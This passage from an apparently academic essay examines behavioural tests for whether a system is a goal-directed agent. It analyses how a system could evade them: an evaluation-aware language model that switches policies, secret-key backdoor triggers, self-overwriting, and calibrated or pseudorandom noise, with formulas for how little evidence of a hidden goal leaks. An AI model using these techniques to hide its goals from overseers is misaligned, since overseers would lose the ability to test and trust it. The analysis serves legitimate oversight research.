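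Santos-Grueiro wrote the switching rule into the conditional policy, so the simulation can't show how often such policies arise. A third policy in the example depends on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The theorem covers this fragility as well as deliberate switching, since the two can look the same during testing.

In the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro set up a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer any request with the label "refuse" if its instructions announce an evaluation and "comply" if they announce ordinary use. With the original announcements, it gave the right label for every unseen request. With reworded announcements that meant the same thing, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases.

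| Reworded announcement | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Ordinary use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Santos-Grueiro takes the drop to mean that in about 84% of cases the model selected a different policy from the one it showed under explicit evaluation. The counts suggest a less dramatic reading, since two-thirds of the answers contained neither label, and 959 of the 960 that contained one were "refuse", whichever announcement came before. The model had apparently learned to recognise particular wording rather than the idea of an evaluation. An overseer who reworded the test would have noticed that something was wrong, but would have seen the hidden "comply" policy only once.

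### When the hypotheses are "agent" and "device"

Part of the theorem applies directly to agency. Any test that uses only a system's record gives the same odds to a disguised agent and a real device with the same record.

Whether the disguised system is an agent depends on what agency is. On Dennett's account, agency is a pattern in behaviour, so the disguised system and a real device can differ only in what they would do in other situations. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes accounts on which a goal causes the behaviour associated with having it. On those accounts, a hidden goal can make a system an agent even while it acts like a device. *Discovering Agents* counts a system as an agent if it would choose its actions differently when they had different effects. By that definition, a triangle that circles only to get the verdict "device" is an agent, because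 it would stop circling if circling no longer produced that verdict.

The mixture of agents in Orseau and colleagues' test doesn't include such a triangle. All of its agents head for a balloon, with some rate of error, and none of them circles until the overseer has gone. The test can separate these agents from devices, given a long enough record, but a disguised system passes because the overseer never included it among the possible agents. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) makes a similar assumption, since its agent hides its goal from an observer who doesn't know that it may be trying to trick her.

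An overseer who suspects trickery could add a pretender to the agent mixture, an agent that behaves exactly as the device mixture predicts while someone is watching. If the pretender gets a share *w* of the agent side's weight, the agent mixture gives every record at least *w* times the probability that the device mixture gives it, so the odds for "device" can never exceed 1/*w* to 1. If *w* is 1/1,024, the circling triangle's odds fall from 290 million to 1 to about 1,024 to 1, and no amount of further circling will raise them above that. The record rules out the agents that openly pursue a balloon, but the pretender and a real device predict it equally well, so their relative probability stays where the overseer set it.

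Passing as a device is also easier than passing as an agent. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that a system can reproduce the behaviour of any system that makes only coarser distinctions, because it can ignore its own finer ones. A triangle with a full map can work out which of the 24 contexts it is in and make the move that a wall-follower would make. But a wall-follower that perceives only its context can't reliably imitate the walk to a balloon, which requires different moves at places that look identical to it. No observer, however perceptive, can detect an exact imitation from behaviour alone.

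Mahran stresses that this proves only that a suitable policy exists, not that a system could easily find or compute it. To imitate a particular target, a system must know how that target's behavior looks to the evaluator. This requirement matters less here than for a strong AI model posing as a particular weaker one, because any sufficiently simple rule will be judged a device.

### How far possibility goes

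None of these results measures how much disguise interferes with a system's goal. The triangle gets no closer to a balloon while it circles, and the theorem would still hold if passing the test meant giving up the goal entirely. The theorem also assumes that the system can tell when someone is testing it, and how well real systems do that is an empirical question.

The agreement under test also has to be perfect. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers systems that behave differently only when a rare trigger is present. If each randomly chosen test case contains the trigger with probability ε, the overseer needs 1/ε cases on average to encounter it, and ln(1/η)/ε cases to reduce the chance of missing it to η. A trigger that appears in one case in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 cases to find with 95% confidence. This assumes the overseer will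 recognise the odd behaviour on seeing it. An agency test that only adds up code lengths might miss it, since a single departure from a routine can add as little as 2.3 nats to the total.

Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trigger can be practically impossible to find if the deployment environment contains a secret key that the testers lack. Such a system could behave as a device until it received the key, so it wouldn't need to recognise tests, but someone or something would have to supply the key.

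Another reason for doubt is that disguise makes a system more complicated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a preference for short theories counts against any theory with a hidden agenda that a proposed non-agentic AI might form. Ten extra bits of agent-like instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence is considered. An overseer could reason the same way about pretenders, which is one way to get the weight of 1/1,024 used above. "Circle" is shorter than "circle until nobody is watching, then head for the blue balloon", so the plain device starts out more probable, and it stays more probable if the record fits both.

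Santos-Grueiro replies to this kind of objection that ordinary training methods produced the switching language model without difficulty. That shows a model can learn such a policy when someone deliberately teaches it, but not that training for some other purpose would produce the same policy. However, a preference for short descriptions is a reasonable guide only when the overseer knows nothing about where a system came from. A system that can rewrite itself and wants to be judged a "device" has a reason to take on the extra complexity if it gains enough by doing so.

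## Two objections to the test that do not depend on disguise

A pretender passes the test by controlling the record, but some critics think comparing description lengths is a poor way to look for agents even when a system hides nothing. Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents*, object that the comparison covers only what a system did, whereas agency depends on what it would have done if its actions had produced different effects. Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is any objective fact about goals for the test to find.

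### A mouse on ice

For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

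If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. The second term covers the times when it slips to the left and the cheese is there. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Changing *p* or *q* can make left the better choice.

| Ends up on chosen side (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left |
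|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch sides if either probability changes in this way, but not if both do, while a mouse that runs right out of habit will keep running right regardless. Smaller changes don't distinguish the two mice. With *p* at 0.6, for example, going right still gives the better chance of cheese, 0.58, so both would keep running right.

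The mouse also has to know about the change. If the experimenter secretly moved the cheese for a single trial, even a mouse that was seeking the cheese couldn't respond. In practice, the experimenter has to keep the new conditions in place over many trials and observe what the mouse settles on.

The experiment can also reveal what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

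### Short behaviours and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues make two complaints about the compression approach. One concerns systems with very few options. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, its behaviour already has a very short description, and citing a goal can't shorten it.

The formulas of Orseau and colleagues confirm this. Suppose the mouse runs right in twenty trials under the original conditions. With two possible moves and only one situation to respond to, the agent and device descriptions are both ln 21, or 3.04 nats, long. They would also be equally long for any other sequence of lefts and rights, so the probability of "agent" stays at 50% however long the experiment runs, whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or running right out of habit.

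Varying the conditions breaks the tie. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right for twenty trials and usually on the left for the next twenty, and the mouse switches sides at once. The agent description now takes 3.7 nats and a rule that doesn't depend on the cheese takes 29.4, so the odds are about 138 billion to 1 for "agent". But if a light shows which side the cheese is usually on, the rule "go towards the light" takes only 6.1 nats, which cuts the odds to about 11 to 1. The experimenter would then have to change the ice as well, because that rule doesn't account for slipping. So this objection applies mainly to records in which nothing important varies, and an overseer can apply the compression test to a more varied record.

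The other objection is that a system can suit a goal by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which makes it ideal for reducing the flow of water. But it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues say that the compression approach may wrongly count the rock as an agent, because the approach uses only what the system actually does.

The rock is not a very convincing example, because it only ever does one thing, and "it stays put" is at least as short a description as "it wants to block the pipe". To fool the test, an accident would have to produce a long list of responses that all served one goal, which is very unlikely. When a complicated mechanism suits a purpose well, a designer, a training procedure or evolution usually made it that way.

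### Frozen policies and what made them

The causal definition takes account of such processes. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, its thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known how the heater worked, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

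Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the frozen policy no longer changes when the consequences of its actions change, so in general it is not an agent.

The two approaches therefore give different answers about AlphaGo's policy network. Orseau and colleagues would call it an agent. Under the causal definition it is not one, because if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would go on playing for more territory and lose. The compression test is useful for predicting how the network will play in ordinary games, and the causal definition is useful for identifying that those predictions will fail if the rules change.

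Whether a policy counts as frozen depends partly on the timescale. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, contrast a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that grows warmer fur over evolutionary time. They also point out that language models can learn some things from their prompts. A model whose weights never change may therefore still adapt if someone tells it in the prompt what has changed.

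The causal definition also depends on what counts as a change of policy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can treat any change in a system's output as adaptation, or say that a system which always gives the same output for the same input never adapts. An overseer using the definition has to decide which changes count before running the experiment.

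### A system that overwrites itself

Suppose a triangle that has been heading for the blue balloon replaces its entire program with a rule for circling and keeps no copy of the old one. The overseer then either swaps the controls, so that "left" moves it right, or announces that circling will now earn the verdict "agent". In either case, the rule issues the same commands as before. The triangle is now a device under the causal definition as well as the compression test.

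However, the triangle was acting as an agent when it rewrote itself. If the overseer's test had favoured following walls, the triangle would have installed a wall-following rule instead. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a policy is chosen, which the chooser can take into account, from changes made afterwards. Here, altering the test changes the rule only if it is done before the rewrite.

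The causal definition thus distinguishes this triangle from one that keeps its old program and circles only while circling helps it, even though their records might be identical.

This leaves the question of what "the system" includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's answer depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer.

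The overwritten triangle is a similar case. A model that includes the rewriting identifies it as the decision and the verdict as the goal. If the investigator leaves the rewriting out but still reruns the whole history under different tests, the circling rule will vary with the test. The method will therefore label the rule as the decision, although the rule can no longer adapt to anything.

Abel and colleagues regard such choices as arbitrary. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers.

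Some writers would like the system itself to determine where its boundary lies. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns of an infinite regress if an outside agent must distinguish a system from its environment. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests, as one possible definition, that an agent has stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself. But a triangle that deletes its planner may preserve the borders of its hardware while destroying those of the program that pursued the balloon, so an overseer still has to decide which borders matter.

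"Arbitrary" seems too strong, though, because an overseer's reason for asking helps determine where the boundary should go. An overseer deciding whether to let the circling program run should include everything that will keep running and could change that program. The overseer can leave out a planner that no longer exists but must include a backup that might reinstall it. If the decision is whether to run the original program again, the boundary should include the rewriting, since the original program did it. Including every creator would be unhelpful because many ordinary tools would then count as agents.

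Drawing the boundary too narrowly is also risky. MacDermott and colleagues model a man whose only choice is whether to turn on his garden sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency within the model, though he can still walk around his garden. An overseer who models only a triangle's moves on the grid could likewise miss its ability to edit its own code.

### A goal that depends on the observer

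Rajcic and Søgaard make the more general objection that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly target maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a policy than chance does, but they extend the argument to other behavioural measures.

They imagine a mouse wandering around a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects its chance of getting cheese, so every policy is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes every system goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They then imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the mouse wanted to reach the black hole, random movement would again be ideal.

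The measures don't detect a goal in these cases. MEG scores any goal that the system can't affect as zero. The formula of Orseau and colleagues rates all four moves equally, so describing twenty steps takes 30.8 nats, slightly more than with random guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. That is a good reason to read zero as "no evidence of this goal" rather than "no such goal". They add that it isn't clear what counts as affecting the goal in the black-hole case, since the mouse's choices may lead to different states with the same utility.

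The harder problem they raise is how precisely to state a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. In general, it is hard to distinguish a goal with *n* conditions from one with an extra condition, such as "unless someone is watching".

An experimenter can separate some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for cream cheese, but finer distinctions will always remain. This is a bigger problem for identifying the goal than for deciding whether the system is an agent, because two goals that predict the same moves both support the verdict "agent". *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same distinction about formal measures of this kind: they show that maximising some utility function approximates the behaviour well, but not that this function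 is the agent's own.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the standard model has only one agent in an otherwise random world. With two mice, one may see the other walk away from the cheese and wonder whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The first mouse's best move depends on how the second decides, and working it out quickly becomes unmanageable. A system and an overseer trying to anticipate each other face much the same problem.

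They think looking inside the system wouldn't remove the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the choice of classifier may be to blame. The result is only weak evidence that the networks contain no goal, because other methods might find one, especially methods that examine a network's activity rather than its raw weights.

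### When every rule is a goal and every goal a rule

The line between agents and devices also becomes less clear if the observer considers every possible rule and goal. Orseau and colleagues discuss doing this with a universal prior, which gives each rule or goal a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its description as a computer program. The observer then doesn't have to list the rules in advance.

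But some of these programs are planners. Take an interpreter that accepts a goal, works out the best actions and performs them. With a goal attached, it is a rule from inputs to outputs, so it belongs among the devices, and it predicts exactly what the agent description predicts. If the interpreter is *K* bits long, including its model of the world, then a goal of ℓ(*u*) bits has a matching device of ℓ(*u*) + *K* bits. Adding up over all goals gives

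*M*_d ≥ 2^(−*K*) · *M*_g, and so odds of agent to device ≤ 2^*K*.

If *K* were 300 bits, the agent description could never lead by more than 208 nats. A system that revealed its goal at a rate of one nat per step would reach that limit after 208 steps, and further evidence would not increase the lead. A lead of 208 nats corresponds to overwhelming odds of 2³⁰⁰ to 1, so the limit matters in practice only if *K* is small.

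*K* depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a built-in command for planning, *K* might be only 5 bits, and then no record could favour "agent" by more than 32 to 1.

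The translation also works in the other direction, through the trivial utility function that rewards a system for following its own rule. Armstrong and Mindermann pair this function with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, and together they reproduce the system's policy exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate descriptions like this are among the simplest that fit the behaviour, so a preference for simplicity won't eliminate them.

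McGregor and colleagues prove a related theorem, that any policy without randomness is the only best one for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the world. For instance, the system might believe that departing from its routine even once would permanently destroy its chance of success. They present this as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, since being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. But they doubt that such beliefs will often help explain a real system, and suspect that limits on a system's memory and reasoning may help identify the more natural explanations.

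If the agent mixture includes these trivial goals, it can imitate any rule without randomness, with a description longer by only a fixed amount plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the record's length. With a universal prior on both sides, the difference in length between the two descriptions would therefore not grow at a steady rate unless the behaviour was random. The grid-world trials avoided this problem because a table of 24 contexts can't contain a planner and a list of four balloons can't contain a trivial goal. Short lists make the test decisive, but they leave out possibilities that a disguised system could exploit.

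### Charging for computation

Orseau and colleagues suggest the speed prior, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. In a simple version, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. Suppose a device plans a 36-step route, with four possible moves at each step, by checking every sequence of moves. There are 4³⁶, or 2⁷², sequences, which adds about 72 bits. But a good route-finding method would solve the same problem almost instantly and incur only a small penalty. The remedy therefore works best where planning is difficult, as in Go.

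Penalising devices for their computation also creates a new imbalance, because the observer works out an agent's best moves without adding anything to the agent description. Since every rule can be rewritten as a trivial goal, everything might start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore propose penalising goals more heavily, for example by giving them a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(*u*)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(*u*)).

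This doubles the effective length of every goal. A trivial goal that contains a 100-bit rule now takes at least 200 bits, while the rule itself takes 100 bits plus a penalty for its running time. The device description therefore has the lower total unless the rule needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps or more. A 10-bit goal grows by only 10 bits.

The correction penalizes agents with complicated goals more heavily. If it doubles the length of a goal, a genuine 500-bit goal would take 1,000 bits, while a device containing a planner and that same goal might need far fewer. The test could then classify such a system as a device even though the system hid nothing. The factor of two is only an example, and the grid-world trials used neither the speed prior nor this correction.

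### Gaming a test without a hidden fact

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is a property of the perspective rather than of the system. This may be so, but a relative measurement can still be useful. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a pedestrian who knows the speed relative to the road can use it to predict when the car will arrive.

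Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this reply. They accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between frames by how well they predict or explain. An overseer could do this by comparing each frame's predictions with behaviour that was not used to choose the frame.

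Even if there is no hidden fact about goals to conceal, a system can still game the test by misleading the overseer about what will happen next. It does so if it produces a record that favours a description which will later fail, and produces that record because of the verdict it will get. Under the causal definition, "because" means that the system would have produced a different record if the test had worked differently.

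The triangle that circles until the overseer leaves and then heads for the balloon is gaming the test. A triangle that starts circling because of a fault and recovers after the test also misleads the overseer, but it isn't gaming the test, because the verdict played no part in its behaviour. The triangle that permanently overwrote itself acted for the sake of the verdict, but it hasn't misled the overseer, because "device" correctly predicts its future behaviour.

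## How much noise hides a goal, and what it costs

Random behaviour is classified as a "device", but only by a small margin. In the 100-move random walk of Orseau and colleagues, "device" led by 2.5 nats, whereas the lead for the circling triangle reached 19.5 nats in only 25 steps.

Both descriptions of the random walk were also longer than pure guessing, by 3.0 nats for the device and 5.5 for the agent. The triangle met eight of the 24 contexts and made every possible move at least twice in five of them, so allowing for habits it didn't have added a few nats to the device description. The agent description fit best with an error rate of around 60%, which is about what an aimless walker would get, because usually one or two of the four moves count as best.

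Part of the device's small lead may arise because the agent model uses a single error rate, which can't fit a random walker exactly. The walker picks a best move half the time where two moves tie for best, but only a quarter of the time where one move is best. A device table can represent uniformly random moves exactly. If this explains the lead, the 2.5 nats aren't evidence of any rule.

The test can only return "agent" or "device" because Orseau and colleagues assume that one or the other produced the record. If an overseer adds chance as a third hypothesis and gives all three equal prior weight, the random walk comes out as 95% "chance", 5% "device" and less than 1% "agent". For the circling triangle, "device" is still 17 million times as probable as "chance". The overseer can therefore easily tell a system that follows a simple rule from one whose behaviour is best explained by chance.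 Whether random behaviour is suspicious depends on what the system is supposed to do. It is expected of a roulette wheel, but in a thermostat it would be a sign of at least a fault.

A system that is still trying to reach its goal should add only as much noise as it needs to hide that goal. Finding that amount requires a measure of how much evidence of the goal a partly random policy still reveals.

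### Measuring evidence against chance

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the comparison with pure chance that Rajcic and Søgaard criticised, is such a measure. For a series of decisions in a known environment, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it as

MEG_u(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( ln π_β(*a*_t | *s*_t) − ln(1/*k*_t) ) ].

Here *a*_t is the action the system takes in situation *s*_t, *k*_t is the number of actions open to it, and E_π is an average over what the system does under its policy π. The policy π_β is what we would predict from the goal *u*. For a single decision, it gives each action a probability proportional to *e* raised to β times the action's expected utility. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The measure uses whichever β predicts the system best, so we don't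 have to assume that the system is competent. Unlike the model of Orseau and colleagues, which makes all mistakes equally likely, this one makes a mistake less likely the more expected utility it loses.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs one way or the other. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it runs toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, and the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats per decision. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

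The less reliable mouse has given up 40% of its expected utility but removed 72% of the evidence. This looks like a good trade for a system in disguise, but the evidence adds up over the many decisions it has to make.

The mouse has to be unpredictable to lower its score; failing on purpose doesn't work. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and the cheese still predicts every move. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but either way the observer would know that the cheese mattered to it.

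MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff, which runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than its chosen action would. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, stepping on the cliff loses 10, and stepping on any other square loses 1. They tested policies that took a random action a set share of the time and the best action otherwise. They scored each policy against the real reward and also against the best-fitting goal found with a small neural network.

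| Random actions | MEG, real reward | MEG, best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

(The first row comes from a separate experiment on optimal policies. The best-fitting goal scores lower there because the search for it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.)

With 10% random actions, the real reward loses almost all its power to predict the agent's behavior. This is probably because a soft-optimal policy that usually takes the right action would hardly ever step off the cliff, while an agent acting at random does so as readily as it makes any other mistake. An overseer who tested only for the official goal might conclude that the agent was barely pursuing it. An overseer who used the network to search for a goal would still find 26 nats of evidence, and removing nearly all of that evidence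 would take about 70% random actions.

The second experiment varied how easy the task was. As the goal grew from one square to three, the MEG of an optimal policy for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose to 18.9 for four squares. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal, because many policies do well at it. The MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 35 nats, because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behavior. An easy goal therefore needs less noise to hide it, but only from an overseer who tests for that exact goal.

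### A slow walk down a corridor

The CliffWorld figures show how much evidence noise removes, but not how much reward the system loses. A simpler example shows both. A system starts in a long corridor, 100 steps from its goal. At each move it steps towards the goal with probability (1 + *v*)/2 and away from it otherwise. It walks straight to the goal when *v* is 1 and wanders at random when *v* is 0.

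It gains *v* steps per move on average, so it takes 100/*v* moves to arrive. The evidence per move, measured against pure chance, is ln 2 minus the entropy of its choice:

ln 2 − *H* = ½(1 + *v*) ln(1 + *v*) + ½(1 − *v*) ln(1 − *v*) ≈ *v*²/2.

At *v* = 0.6 this is 0.19 nats, the same as for the mouse that is right 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much a reward of 1 on arrival is worth at the start, if each move of delay reduces its value by 0.1%.

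| Steps towards goal | *v* | Average moves to arrive | Total evidence | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 69 nats | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 167 | 32 nats | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 500 | 10 nats | 0.61 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 5,000 | 1 nat | 0.05 |

Halving *v* doubles the journey but divides the evidence per move by four, so the total evidence halves. For small *v* the total is about *vL*/2, where *L* is the distance. If the system can afford to give away only *E* nats, it must keep *v* down to 2*E*/*L*, and the journey then takes

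*T* = *L*²/(2*E*) moves.

The time a disguised journey takes grows with the square of its distance. Limiting the evidence for a goal to one nat makes a 100-step journey take 50 times longer and a 1,000-step journey 500 times longer.

Lowering *v* from 1 to 0.6 introduces the first errors, adding only 67 moves and removing 37 nats. This loss makes no practical difference, because the remaining 32 nats still amount to odds of tens of trillions to one against chance. Even 10 nats mean odds of more than 20,000 to 1. The system becomes hard to tell from a random walker only in the last row, and removing the last 9 nats adds 4,500 moves.

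How much a delay matters depends on the goal. With a discount of 0.1% per move, the well-hidden walker keeps about 6% of what the direct one gets, and with a discount of 1% it would keep about 0.001%. A deadline can reduce success even more. If the system has to arrive within 200 moves, it succeeds about 97% of the time at *v* = 0.6, but less than one time in ten thousand at *v* = 0.2. A system that doesn't discount and has no deadline can take 5,000 moves and lose only the chance to do something else in that time.

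The system could also trade evidence against extra moves. Control theorists already do something similar. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) defines the cost of an action as the relative entropy between the controller's chosen behaviour and the "free" dynamics, meaning what would happen without control. The usual reason for this cost is that departing from the free dynamics takes energy. But if the free dynamics are a random walk, the same formula gives the expected evidence per move in the corridor. If a nat of evidence is as bad for the system as *c* extra moves, the total cost is about *L*/*v* + *cvL*/2, which is lowest when *v* = √(2/*c*). A system that would accept 50 extra moves to avoid a nat should step towards its goal 60% of the time, however far away the goal is. It should drop to 51% only if it would accept 5,000 extra moves.

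### When the rival explanation is a device

All of this evidence is against pure chance, whereas the agency test compares a goal with a rule. The test can't distinguish the two in a straight corridor, because a device table can include a constant drift, such as "step forward 60% of the time". As with the mouse on ice, the agent and device descriptions are equally long for every record, so the odds stay even, including when the system walks straight to its goal without any noise.

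Noise matters when the goal calls for different moves in places that look the same. Suppose each point in the corridor has two identical doors, one leading forward and one back, with no pattern to which is on the left. A reactive rule can't tell the doors apart, so it has to guess. An observer who has a map and assumes the right goal can predict the system's choices, so the figures in the table then measure the goal's advantage over the rule as well as over chance.

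Even so, the slowest walker doesn't pass as a device. For a typical journey of 5,000 moves at *v* = 0.02, with equal numbers of lefts and rights, pure guessing takes 3,466 nats. The agent formula takes about 3 nats more, because learning the error rate uses more than the goal saves, and the device formula takes about 4 more. A test with only those two answers would therefore slightly favour "agent", at 73%. If "chance" is a third option with equal weight, it gets about 94%. Adding noise has moved the system from "agent" to "chance", which leaves its behaviour unexplained. To get a strong "device" result, it would have to follow a rule that a device table can learn, and noise doesn't provide one.

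### The square-root law

Rearranging the corridor's formula shows that a system can cover a distance of up to √(2*En*) in *n* moves without giving away more than *E* nats. With the same *E*, a hundred times as many moves allows only ten times the distance.

Engineers have proved the same kind of limit for secret radio messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender, Alice, who wants to get a message to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens to find out whether she is transmitting. Encryption doesn't help her, since the existence of a signal would give her away. She can hide only in the random noise on Willie's channel. They prove that in *n* uses of the channel Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* while keeping Willie's performance as close to guessing as she likes, provided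 that she knows a minimum level for his noise. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* increases either Willie becomes certain to detect her or Bob can no longer reliably read what she sends.

If Alice's signal has power *P* and Willie's noise has power σ², each use of the channel gives Willie approximately *P*²/(4σ⁴) of evidence. To keep the total evidence over *n* uses constant, Alice must reduce *P* in proportion to 1/√*n*. The information she sends per use is proportional to *P* when *P* is small, so the total information grows as *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n*. The same reasoning applies in the corridor, with *v* in place of *P* and distance in place of information.

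According to *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024), the law also holds for binary symmetric channels, which flip each bit with a fixed probability, and a similar law appears in steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions an exception in channels that carry information in the timing of queued packets, where a sender with enough secret key can maintain a constant hidden rate.

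Bash and colleagues also turn nats into error rates. They add the probability that Willie raises a false alarm to the probability that he misses a real transmission. The sum is 1 if he tosses a coin, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about relative entropy, guarantees that no test can push it below 1 − √(*E*/2). For one nat that bound is only 0.29, so the slowest walker in the table has a much weaker guarantee than "one nat" might suggest. To guarantee a sum of at least 0.9, a system would have to stay within 0.02 nats, and its 100-step journey would take 250,000 moves.

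At that point it might as well move at random. If there is a wall just behind the starting point, a walker with no preference reaches the far end in about 10,000 moves on average, and its moves give no evidence against chance. This is one of the two ways Biehl and Polani's adversary could escape notice. It works only because the corridor is short and closed. In a larger space, a random walker might effectively never arrive.

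The law helps an overseer only with goals that need sustained effort. If a goal takes a single correct choice between two options, that choice provides at most 0.69 nats of evidence for the goal, and ten such choices provide at most 6.9, so a system with a goal like that may need no noise to hide it.

The analogy with radio also assumes that the noise is already there. Willie hears static whether or not Alice transmits, so a faint signal doesn't look out of place. If a system is supposed to behave predictably, the overseer could notice the added noise itself, so this disguise suits a system that people already expect to be erratic.

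### Noise that comes from a program

A computer usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. This matters for any test based on description length, because the program and the seed together are a short description of the sequence.

Listing the slowest walker's 5,000 moves as fair coin tosses takes 3,466 nats. If a 2,000-bit program, seed included, generates the random numbers behind the moves, an observer who has that program, the map and the goal can predict every move exactly. The agent description shrinks to about 1,400 nats, plus a little for the goal. An observer using a device description that includes the generator but not the map still has to guess which door leads forward. The evidence for "agent" therefore rises from one nat, when the noise looked truly random, to about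 2,000.

In principle, an observer using the universal prior would detect this, since the prior covers every computable rule, but no one can compute it. The speed prior is computable and would hardly penalise a fast generator, but the observer would still have to find the seed. If the seed has 256 bits and the generator is good, no known method does much better than trying the 2²⁵⁶ possibilities one by one.

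Practical compressors don't search for the short program behind a pseudorandom sequence. A good generator leaves few repeated strings or unusually common symbols for gzip to exploit, so gzip would treat the output as incompressible, as it would the digits of π, which a very short program can print. For an overseer who sees only behaviour, good pseudorandom noise therefore hides a goal as well as truly random noise does.

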